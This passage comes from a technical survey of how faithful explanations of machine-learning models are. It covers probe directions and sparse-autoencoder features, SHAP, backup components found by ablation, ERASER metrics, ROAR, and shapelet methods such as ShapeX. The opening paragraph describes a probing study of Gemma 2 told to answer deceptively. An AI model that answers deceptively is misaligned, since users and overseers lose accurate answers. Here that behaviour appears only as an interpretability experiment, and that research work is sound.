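*Decodability is Not Causality* used such features to analyse a probe direction that does affect behaviour. The language model Gemma 2 was told to answer deceptively, then judged whether factual statements were true or false. The probe's direction in the model's activations separated true statements from false ones, and removing it changed the model's answer for 18.1% of statements. The experiment then tested which of the autoencoder's 16,384 features were responsible for this effect.

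| Removed from the activations | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features ranked highly for both alignment and their effect on the answer, as estimated from gradients | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features most aligned with the probe had only about a third of the effect of the whole direction. Feature i adds fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the probe's output, where w is the probe's weight vector, fᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 4 adds 1.2. Ranking by alignment alone therefore favours features that may rarely be active.

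The failure is narrower than the title suggests, because combining the probe's weights with the features' activity recovered nearly the whole effect. Finding out which ranking was better still required an intervention. The affected features did not make the model honest or dishonest. In a test of 800 statements, removing the 16 features in the table's third row changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true". The model had originally answered "true" 710 times, so there were few "false" answers to change, but a larger share of the "true" answers changed.

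### SHAP rankings and measured effects

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP can find the sparse features that matter. They trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the sparse features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to a probe's output. Then they raised the activity of 116 features, one at a time, and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

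The size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation with the size of the effects of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural-network probe. The correlations for direction (whether a feature pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful") were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. Three attribution methods applied to the neural-network probe agreed much more closely with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness.

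This test compares SHAP's explanation of the probe with effects in the language model, so the two could match poorly even if SHAP described the probe perfectly. SHAP did describe the linear probe perfectly, because SHAP values for a linear formula are exact. The mismatch in that case is between what the probe uses and what GPT-2 uses.

The result for direction has a simpler explanation, at least for the linear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activity in those sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both groups were random samples of the same reviews, so the sign of the difference is largely due to chance. The probe's weights, which don't involve this averaging, correlated with the direction of the effects at 0.41. SHAP scores for individual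 sentences also avoid the problem, but for the features active in a sentence, they correlated with direction at only 0.14.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited reviews and checked whether SHAP picked out the features whose activity had changed. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a review's only sentiment word, it scored 0.52. All these results come from one model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task. When they repeated the main test on ten random samples of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

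### When another feature takes over

All of these interventions treat a feature as unused if changing it has no effect. This can be wrong when another feature carries the same information. Suppose a chest X-ray model responds to both the contrast and the sharpness of an image, and either is enough to identify the scanner. Removing contrast alone might not change any diagnosis, even if the diagnoses depend on which scanner was used.

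The fruit sorter shows how to detect this. The table gives the effect of changing only the colour for four possible heads.

| The head opens the lemon chute for fruit that is | A long yellow fruit turns green | A short green fruit turns yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | decision changes | decision changes |
| Yellow or long | no change | decision changes |
| Yellow and long | decision changes | no change |
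| Long | no change | no change |

Adding yellow to a typical lime distinguishes the "yellow or long" head from the one that ignores colour, but removing it from a typical lemon does not. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend both kinds of test for this reason. Replacing activations in a normal run with those from an altered input shows whether the normal activations are necessary, and copying normal activations into a run on the altered input shows whether they are sufficient.

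Testing features one after another and discarding those that seem unnecessary is also risky. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that for an "or" of two features, such a search discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so the result depends only on the order of testing.

Real networks do compensate in this way. GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three components called name movers help to write the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, but the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight other components had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held those eight at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

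They prove that no score based on a component's own activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact network can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because both can look identical until something else fails. Their method therefore measures each component twice:

growth = (effect of removing it after the main components are gone) − (effect of removing it while they are present)

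When the "yellow or long" head classifies a long yellow fruit, removing the colour has no effect while the length is present but reverses the decision once the length is gone, so the growth in its effect is positive. Removing an irrelevant feature such as weight has no effect in either case. On GPT-2's known backups, this measure scored 0.94 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact network. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three components that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so general damage alone does not explain the high score.

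### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that these components are dormant. They argue that the apparent backups, which they call counterweights, always work against the main signal, and that removing the signal only removes what the counterweights were opposing.

Complete removal cannot settle this, because a backup that switches on and a counterweight that relaxes would both seem to help afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues therefore weakened the main signal by degrees. They express its strength as a dose λ, which is 1 in the normal network, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes the two classes, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite class. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the dose falls below some level. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line:

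E(λ) = a + γλ, with γ < 0

If a is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal network, 1 when the signal is neutral, and 4 when it is reversed.

They tested four language models on true-or-false questions. Of 81 internal features that the main signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ to within about 9% of each feature's range. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten components they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. The results at intermediate doses rule out an abrupt switch for these components, but other smooth curves might fit as well. At doses beyond −1, the response levelled off.

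Gong and colleagues' figures are compatible with this account, since the eight backups already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers. The two accounts differ about what the components do in the normal network, but under both, a component can matter to the output even if removing it changes little, and removing it together with the components it compensates for is a better test than removing it alone.

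Removal can also make a feature look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, while permanently damaging the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other regions that can produce the song on their own. Removing a feature from a network may likewise disturb later layers by giving them activations unlike any they received in training. Replacing the feature's value with one from another real input reduces this risk, and making a change of the same size in a random direction shows how much of the effect any disturbance would have caused.

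## How is faithfulness measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Researchers usually measure an explanation's faithfulness by changing the input, such as by removing the features the explanation names, and checking whether the model responds as it should if the explanation is right. There are many ways to do this, and two reasonable measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

In this section's formulas, s(x) is the model's score, usually a probability, for the class it predicts for input x. When the input changes, s is still the score for the class predicted for the original input.

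### Keeping the named features or removing them

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, defines two widely used measures. If an explanation names a set of features R, such as a few words of a review, they are

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being negative, and the explanation consists of the word "dull". If the probability is 0.8 for that word alone and 0.5 for the review without it, the sufficiency is 0.1 (0.9 − 0.8) and the comprehensiveness is 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5). A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the words raised the probability of the model's original prediction.

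Some explanations score every word instead of selecting a few. For these, *ERASER* takes as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset, or averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. It also measures how much the selected words overlap with those that people marked, but treats this as a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The two measures can disagree when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose the score is 0.6 if a or b is present, plus 0.4 if g is present. When all three are present, the score is 1.

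| Features named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| g | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| a and b | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| a and g | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Feature a ranks above g on sufficiency because a alone preserves more of the score. Feature g ranks above a on comprehensiveness because b makes up for the loss of a, but nothing makes up for the loss of g. The measures also disagree on the best pair of features, which is a and g for sufficiency but a and b for comprehensiveness.

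Both measures are correct about the model, but they test different claims. Sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough to support the prediction, and comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes comprehensiveness as a check for false positives (unimportant features that the explanation includes) and sufficiency as a check for false negatives (important features that it omits). These descriptions fail for a and b, both of which the model uses. An explanation that names only a has a comprehensiveness of 0, as if a were a false positive, and one that names a and g has perfect sufficiency even though it omits b.

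### Deletion curves and infidelity

A deletion curve tracks the model's score as features are removed one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested heat maps this way. An insertion curve tracks the score as features are restored in the same order to an empty or blurred input, and here the score should rise quickly.

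For the model with features a, b and g, deleting features in the order g, a, b takes the score from 1 to 0.6, 0.6 and then 0, while the order a, g, b takes it to 1, 0.6 and then 0. The score falls sooner when g is deleted first, so the ranking with g first does better on the deletion curve. Inserting features in the order g, a, b gives scores of 0.4, 1 and 1, while a, g, b gives 0.6, 1 and 1, so the ranking with a first does better on the insertion curve.

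Infidelity tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. If vᵢ is the attribution of feature i and I is a change subtracted from the input, then

infidelity = average over I of (Σᵢ vᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The sum is the fall in score that the attributions predict, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better. When the changes remove whole features, the predicted fall is the sum of those features' attributions.

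The result depends on which changes the tester tries. If all the features are absent in the reference input, SHAP scores a and b at 0.3 each and g at 0.4. Another method might score each feature by the effect of removing only that feature, which gives 0 for both a and b and 0.4 for g.

| Features removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by SHAP | Fall predicted by single removals |
|---|---|---|---|
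| a | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| g | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a and b | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| a and g | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| b and g | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| All three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If the tester removes only one feature at a time, SHAP's infidelity is 0.06 and the other method's is 0. If the tester tries all seven removals equally often, SHAP's is about 0.05 and the other method's is about 0.10, so the ranking reverses.

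### When removal creates a strange input

All these measures run the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Scattering thousands of grey pixels over a photograph removes information, but it also adds a new pattern. If the score falls, the missing pixels may have mattered, or the model may have responded badly to the grey ones.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the original network failed largely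 because it had not been trained on such images.

One remedy is to fill the gap with something more natural. Sarpong and Commey list blurred content, samples from the data and the output of a generative model, and note that someone must then check the generative model too. A realistic replacement can also restore the information the tester meant to remove. Suppose a tester is checking Model A, the fruit sorter that decides by colour, and replaces the colour of a long yellow fruit with that of another long fruit from the training data. All the long fruit in that data are yellow, so the decision never changes and colour seems irrelevant. Replacing the yellow with green shows that Model A uses colour, although its training data contains no long green fruit.

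### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image.
2. A program replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. A new network, starting from random weights, learns from the altered training images and classifies the altered test images.
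4. The experimenter repeats this for several shares, and compares the fall in accuracy with the fall for randomly chosen pixels.

A large fall in accuracy means the highest-ranked pixels contained information the new network could not replace. In the reverse test, keep and retrain (KAR), the new network receives only the highest-ranked pixels, and its accuracy should stay high.

Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs, but the retrained network is not the one that the attributions explain. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on a different attribution method, notes that ROAR is therefore more informative about the key features of a dataset than about a particular model. In the fruit sorter example, "colour" is a perfect explanation of Model A, but a new sorter trained without colour learns to use length and still classifies every fruit correctly, so ROAR would score the explanation as worthless.

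Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant features can mask one another, so they measure accuracy at several levels of removal to catch the sharp drop when the last copy is removed. They also make an exception for models that explicitly select features, for which the experimenter should hide the ignored inputs before retraining. Model A ignores length, so the experimenter hides it, and removing colour then lowers accuracy to 50%, as it should. But the experimenter has to know already which features the model ignores, which is often what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

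The ROAR paper uses artificial data to show that the features a model relies on can differ from those that are informative in the dataset. Each data point had 16 features, only four of which were related to the label. The paper ranks the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 unrelated ones at the top, and removes them in that order. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove. The paper concludes that ROAR exposed a bad ranking that had scored well on the test without retraining.

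But the original model did use the 12 features. In their formula, the same source of random noise affects all 16. Suppose one feature is signal plus noise and another is only noise. The second feature is useless by itself for predicting the label, but a linear model can subtract it from the first to recover the signal. The original model could use the 12 features this way to cancel noise in the other four, so its accuracy fell when the 12 were removed. After retraining, the new model could cancel the noise using only the four informative features. The test without retraining therefore correctly identified the features the original model used, while ROAR correctly identified which features predict the label.

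Retraining also creates new cues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an attribution method always marks the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. This may be because a network can guess isolated missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing region.

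### Planting a feature that the model must use

Explanations are easier to test when the experimenter already knows what the model uses. Sarpong and Commey describe a method by Bastings and colleagues that provides this knowledge for text classifiers. The experimenter adds words that predict the label to the training texts, confirms that the trained model relies on them, and checks whether an attribution method ranks them near the top.

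Planting shortcut words tests whether the highest-scoring features are the ones the model relies on. It is essential to confirm that the model relies on the planted words, since a word can distinguish the classes without the model using it. The test covers only those words, and success with an obvious shortcut may not carry over to subtler features.

A simpler check can rule out some explanations without any knowledge of what the model uses. The experimenter replaces the trained weights with random ones, and if the explanation doesn't change, it cannot depend on what the model learned. The drawing of the ten best shapelets for GunPoint would fail this check if only the head were randomised, because the program ranks the shapelets before any head exists. Sarpong and Commey treat passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because an explanation can depend on the weights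 and still misdescribe them.

They also cite experiments by Tomsett and colleagues in which an attribution method that ranked first by one measure often ranked last by another. They recommend using several measures and reporting any disagreement.

### One model, three verdicts

Shanklin and colleagues explain such disagreements by breaking a faithfulness test into three components:

- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs that the test tries;
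- the assessment, which specifies what response counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation, which combines the assessments into one number.

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when the features named by the explanation are removed, and a larger fall counts as better. A deletion curve also treats larger falls as better, but it averages the results of removing different numbers of features. Under infidelity, a large fall counts in the explanation's favour only if the attributions predicted it.

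Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank attributions in opposite orders. They use a single model that scores 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three lists of attributions, using the two highest-scoring features in each list to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The best value in each column is in bold.

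| Attributions | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The explanation in the top row has zero infidelity because it matches the four single removals exactly. But it has the worst sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. Features 3 and 4 alone give a score of 6, and removing them leaves a score of only 1, which gives the best comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially strange.

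Measures of faithfulness might conflict because researchers disagree about what faithfulness is, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a third reason, which is that faithfulness requires an explanation to make an accurate claim about the model but doesn't determine what the claim is. For example, the explanation "features 1 and 2" could mean that these features are enough for the prediction or that the prediction would be worse without them. Faithfulness is therefore not fully specified until someone says what the explanation is for.

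The a, b and g example supports this view, because better measurement would not make sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree. The argument against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker. All eight measures analysed in the paper judge an explanation by the model's scores on actual and altered inputs, so they unsurprisingly share a standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must cite numbers the model computes has a different standard, which no test of this kind could satisfy. The paper limits its conclusion to explanations that score or select input features, and it leaves out ROAR because ROAR changes the model as well as the input.

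### Reasons for refusing a loan

The purpose of an explanation can settle some of these choices, and Shanklin and colleagues examine a case in which the law helps define that purpose. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The rule is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors in their records.

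Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing the reasons listed in a credit denial notice. The method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant's score with that of a reference profile the bank would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

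The reference profile an applicant is compared with determines where the applicant appears to fall short. The bank researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. An applicant's credit history might be much shorter than in that profile but no shorter than that of people who barely qualified for a loan. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, since the notice has to explain why the lender refused this applicant and where the application fell short. One of the regulator's examples also compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark.

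The purpose of the notice doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4 together but by nothing alone, while missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

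Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice, which is the same problem as with a and b. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open and say that a lender who uses the Shapley rule has to justify it by the purpose of the notice.

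### Can one definition settle the matter?

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, take the opposite approach and look for a definition that only one method can meet. They consider classifiers whose features vary continuously and whose scores change smoothly. An attribution is qualitatively faithful if its sign is right, meaning that raising a feature with a positive attribution raises the score. It is quantitatively faithful if its size is right too. For a small change h to the features,

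s(x + h) = s(x) + Σᵢ hᵢvᵢ + e(h)

where the error e(h) must shrink faster than the change itself. They prove that only one list of attributions meets this condition, the gradient, which consists of the derivatives of the score with respect to each feature.

The definition is local because a single number often cannot describe a feature's effect everywhere. In one of their examples, an anomaly detector gives a high score when a measurement is far from 0 in either direction. Raising the measurement from −0.5 to 0 lowers the score from 0.56 to 0.5, but raising it from −0.5 to 1 increases the score to 0.73. Neither a positive nor a negative sign for the feature describes both changes. Many health risks follow this pattern. For example, being underweight and being overweight can both be dangerous.

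Potyka and colleagues' result is sound, but it follows largely from their definition, which is nearly the textbook definition of a derivative. It also applies only to tiny changes. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a score of 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034 but setting x to 0 lowers the score by 0.993. A doctor could use the gradient to estimate the effect of slightly different blood pressure, but would need something closer to the second number to judge whether blood pressure mattered at all. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that they chose one of the possible ways to measure a feature's impact.

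The same choice affects their experiments. They compared attributions with the weights of logistic regressions, which give the true direction and order of the features' effects. On three datasets, the average rank correlation for SHAP was between −0.07 and 0.27, and they conclude that SHAP can be unfaithful. But SHAP gives a feature at its average value a score of zero, however large its weight, so part of the low correlation arises because SHAP scores and weights measure different things.

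Madsen and colleagues offer a definition that leaves room for different purposes. It has two conditions, and both refer to a chosen set of changes. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict the effect of each change to within a stated tolerance ξ:

|actual change in output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The second condition, validity, requires changes of a kind that occurred in the model's training or that the training explicitly prepared it to handle. Gradients often fail the agreement condition if the reader wants to know the effect of removing a feature, and deletion tests that use arbitrary replacements fail the validity condition.

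Training a model on masked inputs is one way to meet the validity condition. Madsen and colleagues trained a language model to fill in missing tokens (words or parts of words). They replaced each token in a training text with a mask symbol with probability t, and varied t between 0 and 1, so the texts ranged from almost complete to almost entirely masked. When a tester later masks a word to measure its importance, the model has already learned to treat the symbol as missing information.

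Training on randomly masked inputs doesn't cover every pattern of masking, however. A comprehensiveness test might mask every opinion word in a review and nothing else, which random masking would rarely do. Masked training doesn't ensure that the measures agree, either. In the a, b and g example, attributions of 0, 0 and 0.4 exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but they predict no fall when a and b are removed together, and the actual fall is 0.6. An explanation can thus be faithful for changes to one feature and unfaithful for changes to two, even if training included both kinds of change. Masked training also produces a different model, so it can't be used to test an explanation of a model already trained without masks.

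### What counts as removing a shapelet or a prototype?

These measures were designed for words and pixels, which a tester can delete. A shapelet or prototype explanation names a feature value, such as a distance or a similarity score, so a tester can change either that value or the input it was computed from. Overwriting the value before it reaches the classifier's head tests whether the head responds to it as the explanation claims. Editing the matched part of the input and rerunning the whole classifier also tests whether the value depends on that part.

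Overwriting a feature requires a replacement value, and zero is the wrong one for a shapelet distance because it means a perfect match. Suppose a leaf is 4.8 from Ye and Keogh's false-nettle shapelet, within the threshold of 5.1. If a tester "removes" the feature by setting the distance to 0, the label stays the same and comprehensiveness is zero, even though the classifier uses only that distance. The tester should instead substitute a distance typical of leaves without the shape. For a stinging nettle, where the explanation is the lack of a match, the tester should substitute a distance within the threshold.

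A score of zero would mean no similarity to a prototype, but ProtoPNet's similarity scores never quite reach zero. Madsen and colleagues recommend keeping edits to internal features within the range that the model produces on real inputs. Replacing one prototype's score with a low score from another photograph stays within that range, but setting 1,990 of the 2,000 scores to their lowest values at once might still give the head a combination that no photograph produces.

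In the penguin network, the result of a sufficiency test depends on which values replace the other activations. In image 1, the royal penguin scored 115 and the emperor 47, a lead of 68 points, and the explanation named the royal's beak. If a tester keeps the beak's activation and sets the other four to 0, the royal's lead rises to 80, so the beak seems more than sufficient. If the other four take their values from image 2 instead, the emperor wins by 22 points. Testers don't have to choose replacement values when the explanation is a set of prototypes that guarantees the class, because the guarantee holds for every value the unlisted activations could take.

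Infidelity is not very informative for a linear head. The contributions exactly predict the effect of overwriting any features, so infidelity is zero whatever the features mean. It becomes informative when the tester edits the photograph or time series instead, because the prediction then also depends on how the extractor responds to the edit.

When a tester removes a stretch of a series, the result can depend on what fills the gap. In the earlier example, the shapelet (1, 3, 1) had a distance of 1 from the series (2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 2), and the best match was the stretch (1, 4, 1). If the classifier counts any distance below 2.5 as a match, replacing that stretch with the average of the series, which is 2, removes the match, because the resulting flat line has a distance of 3. Joining the ends of the stretch with a straight line instead gives (2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2). The last three values then become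 the best match, with a distance of 2, so the classifier still counts the shapelet as present. Because the extractor searches the whole series, a tester who wants to remove a shapelet has to check that no other stretch matches it and that the filling has not created a match with a different shapelet.

In photographs, too, covering the box around a matched patch may leave a similar patch elsewhere, and the edge of the cover may affect the score. If overwriting a prototype's activation changes the decision but covering its box does not, the head probably uses the prototype, and either the box is in the wrong place or another patch is activating the prototype.

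To apply ROAR, a tester would delete the shapelet from the list and train a new head on the remaining distances. The five best shapelets for GunPoint are nearly the same dip, so deleting one would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, even if the original head relied on it heavily. The tester could delete all the near-duplicates together, but if the program also searched for shapelets again, it would find the dip again. To prevent this, the tester has to remove the dip from the recordings themselves.

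A planted feature for a shapelet classifier would be a shape, such as a small bump added to every series of one class. Finding the bump among the chosen shapelets would show only that the search had found it. The tester would still have to confirm that the classifier head's decision changes when the series' distance to the bump changes, and then check whether the explanation ranks the bump near the top.

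## How do subsequence explanations compare with saliency maps, LIME and SHAP?

A shapelet classifier computes the distances used in its explanations. Many of the most accurate time series classifiers don't compute such distances and are instead deep networks or rely on thousands of random filters. Researchers explain these classifiers with post hoc methods such as saliency maps, LIME and SHAP, or with newer post hoc methods that score whole subsequences. Researchers who developed the newer methods argue that subsequence explanations are easier to understand and more faithful.

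Testing points one at a time can miss a subsequence that determines the classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier labels a hand movement "gun" unless the signal falls below a certain level, and in one recording it stays below that level for ten points in a row. Replacing any one of those points changes nothing because the other nine are still low, so a method that tests each point separately would score them all at zero, although replacing all ten would reverse the decision. Shapley values would divide the credit among the ten points, but computing them for every point of a long series takes too much time. SHAP users therefore usually cut a series into windows and score each window, which is already a kind of subsequence explanation, so the practical question is how to choose the subsequences.

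### ShapeX: shapelets learned from the labels

ShapeX, which Huang, Jin and colleagues introduced in *SHAPEX* (2025), explains a trained classifier in three stages:

1. **Learning shapelets.** The program slides a set of short curves along each training series and measures how well each curve matches at every position. A small classifier learns to predict the dataset's labels from these match scores. Training adjusts the curves so that they help to predict the labels, resemble the stretches they match best and differ from one another.
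2. **Cutting the series.** In the series to be explained, the program finds the points where one shapelet matches much better than the others. The points it finds for each shapelet form a segment.
3. **Scoring the segments.** The program replaces different combinations of segments with straight lines, runs the classifier each time, and computes a Shapley value for each segment.

Suppose a series has two segments, a dip and a bump. The classifier's output is 0.9 with both, 0.7 with only the dip, 0.3 with only the bump and 0.2 with neither. Restoring the dip raises the output by 0.5 if the bump is absent and by 0.6 if it is present, so the dip's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.55. The bump's is 0.15, the average of 0.1 and 0.2. ShapeX then takes the absolute value and divides it equally among the segment's points, so its map doesn't show whether a segment raised or lowered the output.

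ShapeX doesn't use the classifier under study until the third stage. The shapelets are discriminative features of the dataset, and they would be the same for any classifier trained on it. ShapeX's formula keeps points that fall in no segment hidden in every run, so they can't receive credit. If the classifier relies on something the shapelets don't capture, the explanation will leave it out.

### A high score without running the classifier

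Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on series where they knew which points should matter. In their synthetic data, the number or type of inserted patterns determined the class. In a set of heart recordings, the marked points were the QRS complexes, the sharp spikes in each beat. They scored explanations by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if an explanation ranks every marked point above every unmarked one.

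The experiments compared ShapeX with seven other methods, but not with LIME or standard SHAP. One of the seven was Integrated Gradients, which is related to saliency maps and adds up derivatives between a baseline and the actual input. The experiments also included a version of ShapeX that used the shapelets' match scores as the explanation instead of Shapley values. The table gives the results for a transformer classifier.

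| Data | Integrated Gradients | Best rival | Match scores alone | Full ShapeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Number of patterns, ordinary height | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Number of patterns, extra height | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Type of pattern, ordinary height | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The match scores alone score higher than every other method on all four datasets, even though computing them doesn't involve running the classifier. A method can therefore score highest on this test by finding what separates the classes in the data, whether or not the classifier uses it.

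The marked points are still a reasonable guide in the synthetic data, because an accurate classifier must use the inserted patterns. They are less reliable for the heart recordings. Huang and colleagues describe the task as detecting atrial fibrillation, which doctors recognise partly by the absence of the small P wave before each QRS complex. If a classifier checked for P waves, an explanation that showed this would score badly.

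ShapeX's score on the heart recordings hardly changed when Huang and colleagues used it to explain different classifiers. It scored 0.723 for the transformer, 0.720 for a convolutional network and 0.721 for a recurrent network, while Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.42 to 0.50. They attribute this stability to ShapeX preserving true causal relationships. The scores would also be stable if the explanation depended mostly on the data and very little on the classifier.

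Another of their tests did depend on the classifier. They altered the lowest-scoring points in 112 standard datasets and measured how well the classifier still predicted the labels. ShapeX had the highest average at every level of alteration and ranked first most often, though not on every dataset. On two datasets, they also replaced the shapelet-based segments with equal-length windows, and the results were clearly worse. This was their closest test to a comparison with window-based SHAP. But because the test measures whether predictions match the labels rather than the classifier's original outputs, it favours a method that learned its segments from the labels.

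### What the interventions establish

Huang and colleagues claim that ShapeX reveals causal relationships, while most other methods reveal only correlations. They prove that a segment's Shapley value equals a conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect of a treatment in given circumstances. Here, the treatment is keeping the segment instead of replacing it with a straight line, the circumstances are which other segments remain, and the outcome is the classifier's output.

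The result describes an effect on the classifier, because ShapeX changes the input and runs the classifier again. However, the proof only substitutes one definition into another and doesn't depend on the segments matching shapelets. It would work equally well for equal-length windows or random segments, so it gives no reason to consider ShapeX more causal than SHAP, which makes the same kind of change.

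One stated assumption is that a segment's effect doesn't depend on which other segments are hidden. The example above violates it, because the dip's effect was 0.5 without the bump and 0.6 with it. Shapley values are designed to average over such differences. The proof requires only the weaker assumption that each combination of segments produces one definite output.

Even then, hiding a segment may change its values differently depending on which other segments are hidden. Suppose two neighbouring segments have the values (1, 5, 3) and (7, 2, 1). Replacing only the left one with a straight line gives (1, 2, 3). If the program hides both and draws one line across them, the left one becomes (1, 1, 1). The Shapley value averages over these different changes. The proof also requires every combination of segments, but ShapeX uses only those connected in time so that it runs faster. Huang and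 colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result an approximation.

The ShapeX paper makes the broader claim that ShapeX finds the real causes of the class, and it supports this with knowledge of the subject. In a dataset of finger-bone outlines from X-rays, the task is to tell mature bones from immature ones. Doctors look at the growth plate, which usually appears between points 40 and 60 of the outline. ShapeX highlighted that region, while two rival methods highlighted peaks and valleys elsewhere. ShapeX's explanation is therefore more plausible to a doctor, but the rivals' explanations would be the faithful ones if the classifier responded to those peaks and valleys.

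### Implet: segments built from the model's attributions

Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Implet*, raise this concern about shapelets learned from data, which may capture the data's characteristics and not the model's behaviour. Their method starts with an attribution for the trained model, such as a saliency map, and groups high-scoring points into stretches that they call implets. The score for the stretch from point l to point r is

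s(l, r) = Σᵢ |wᵢ| + λ(r − l + 1)

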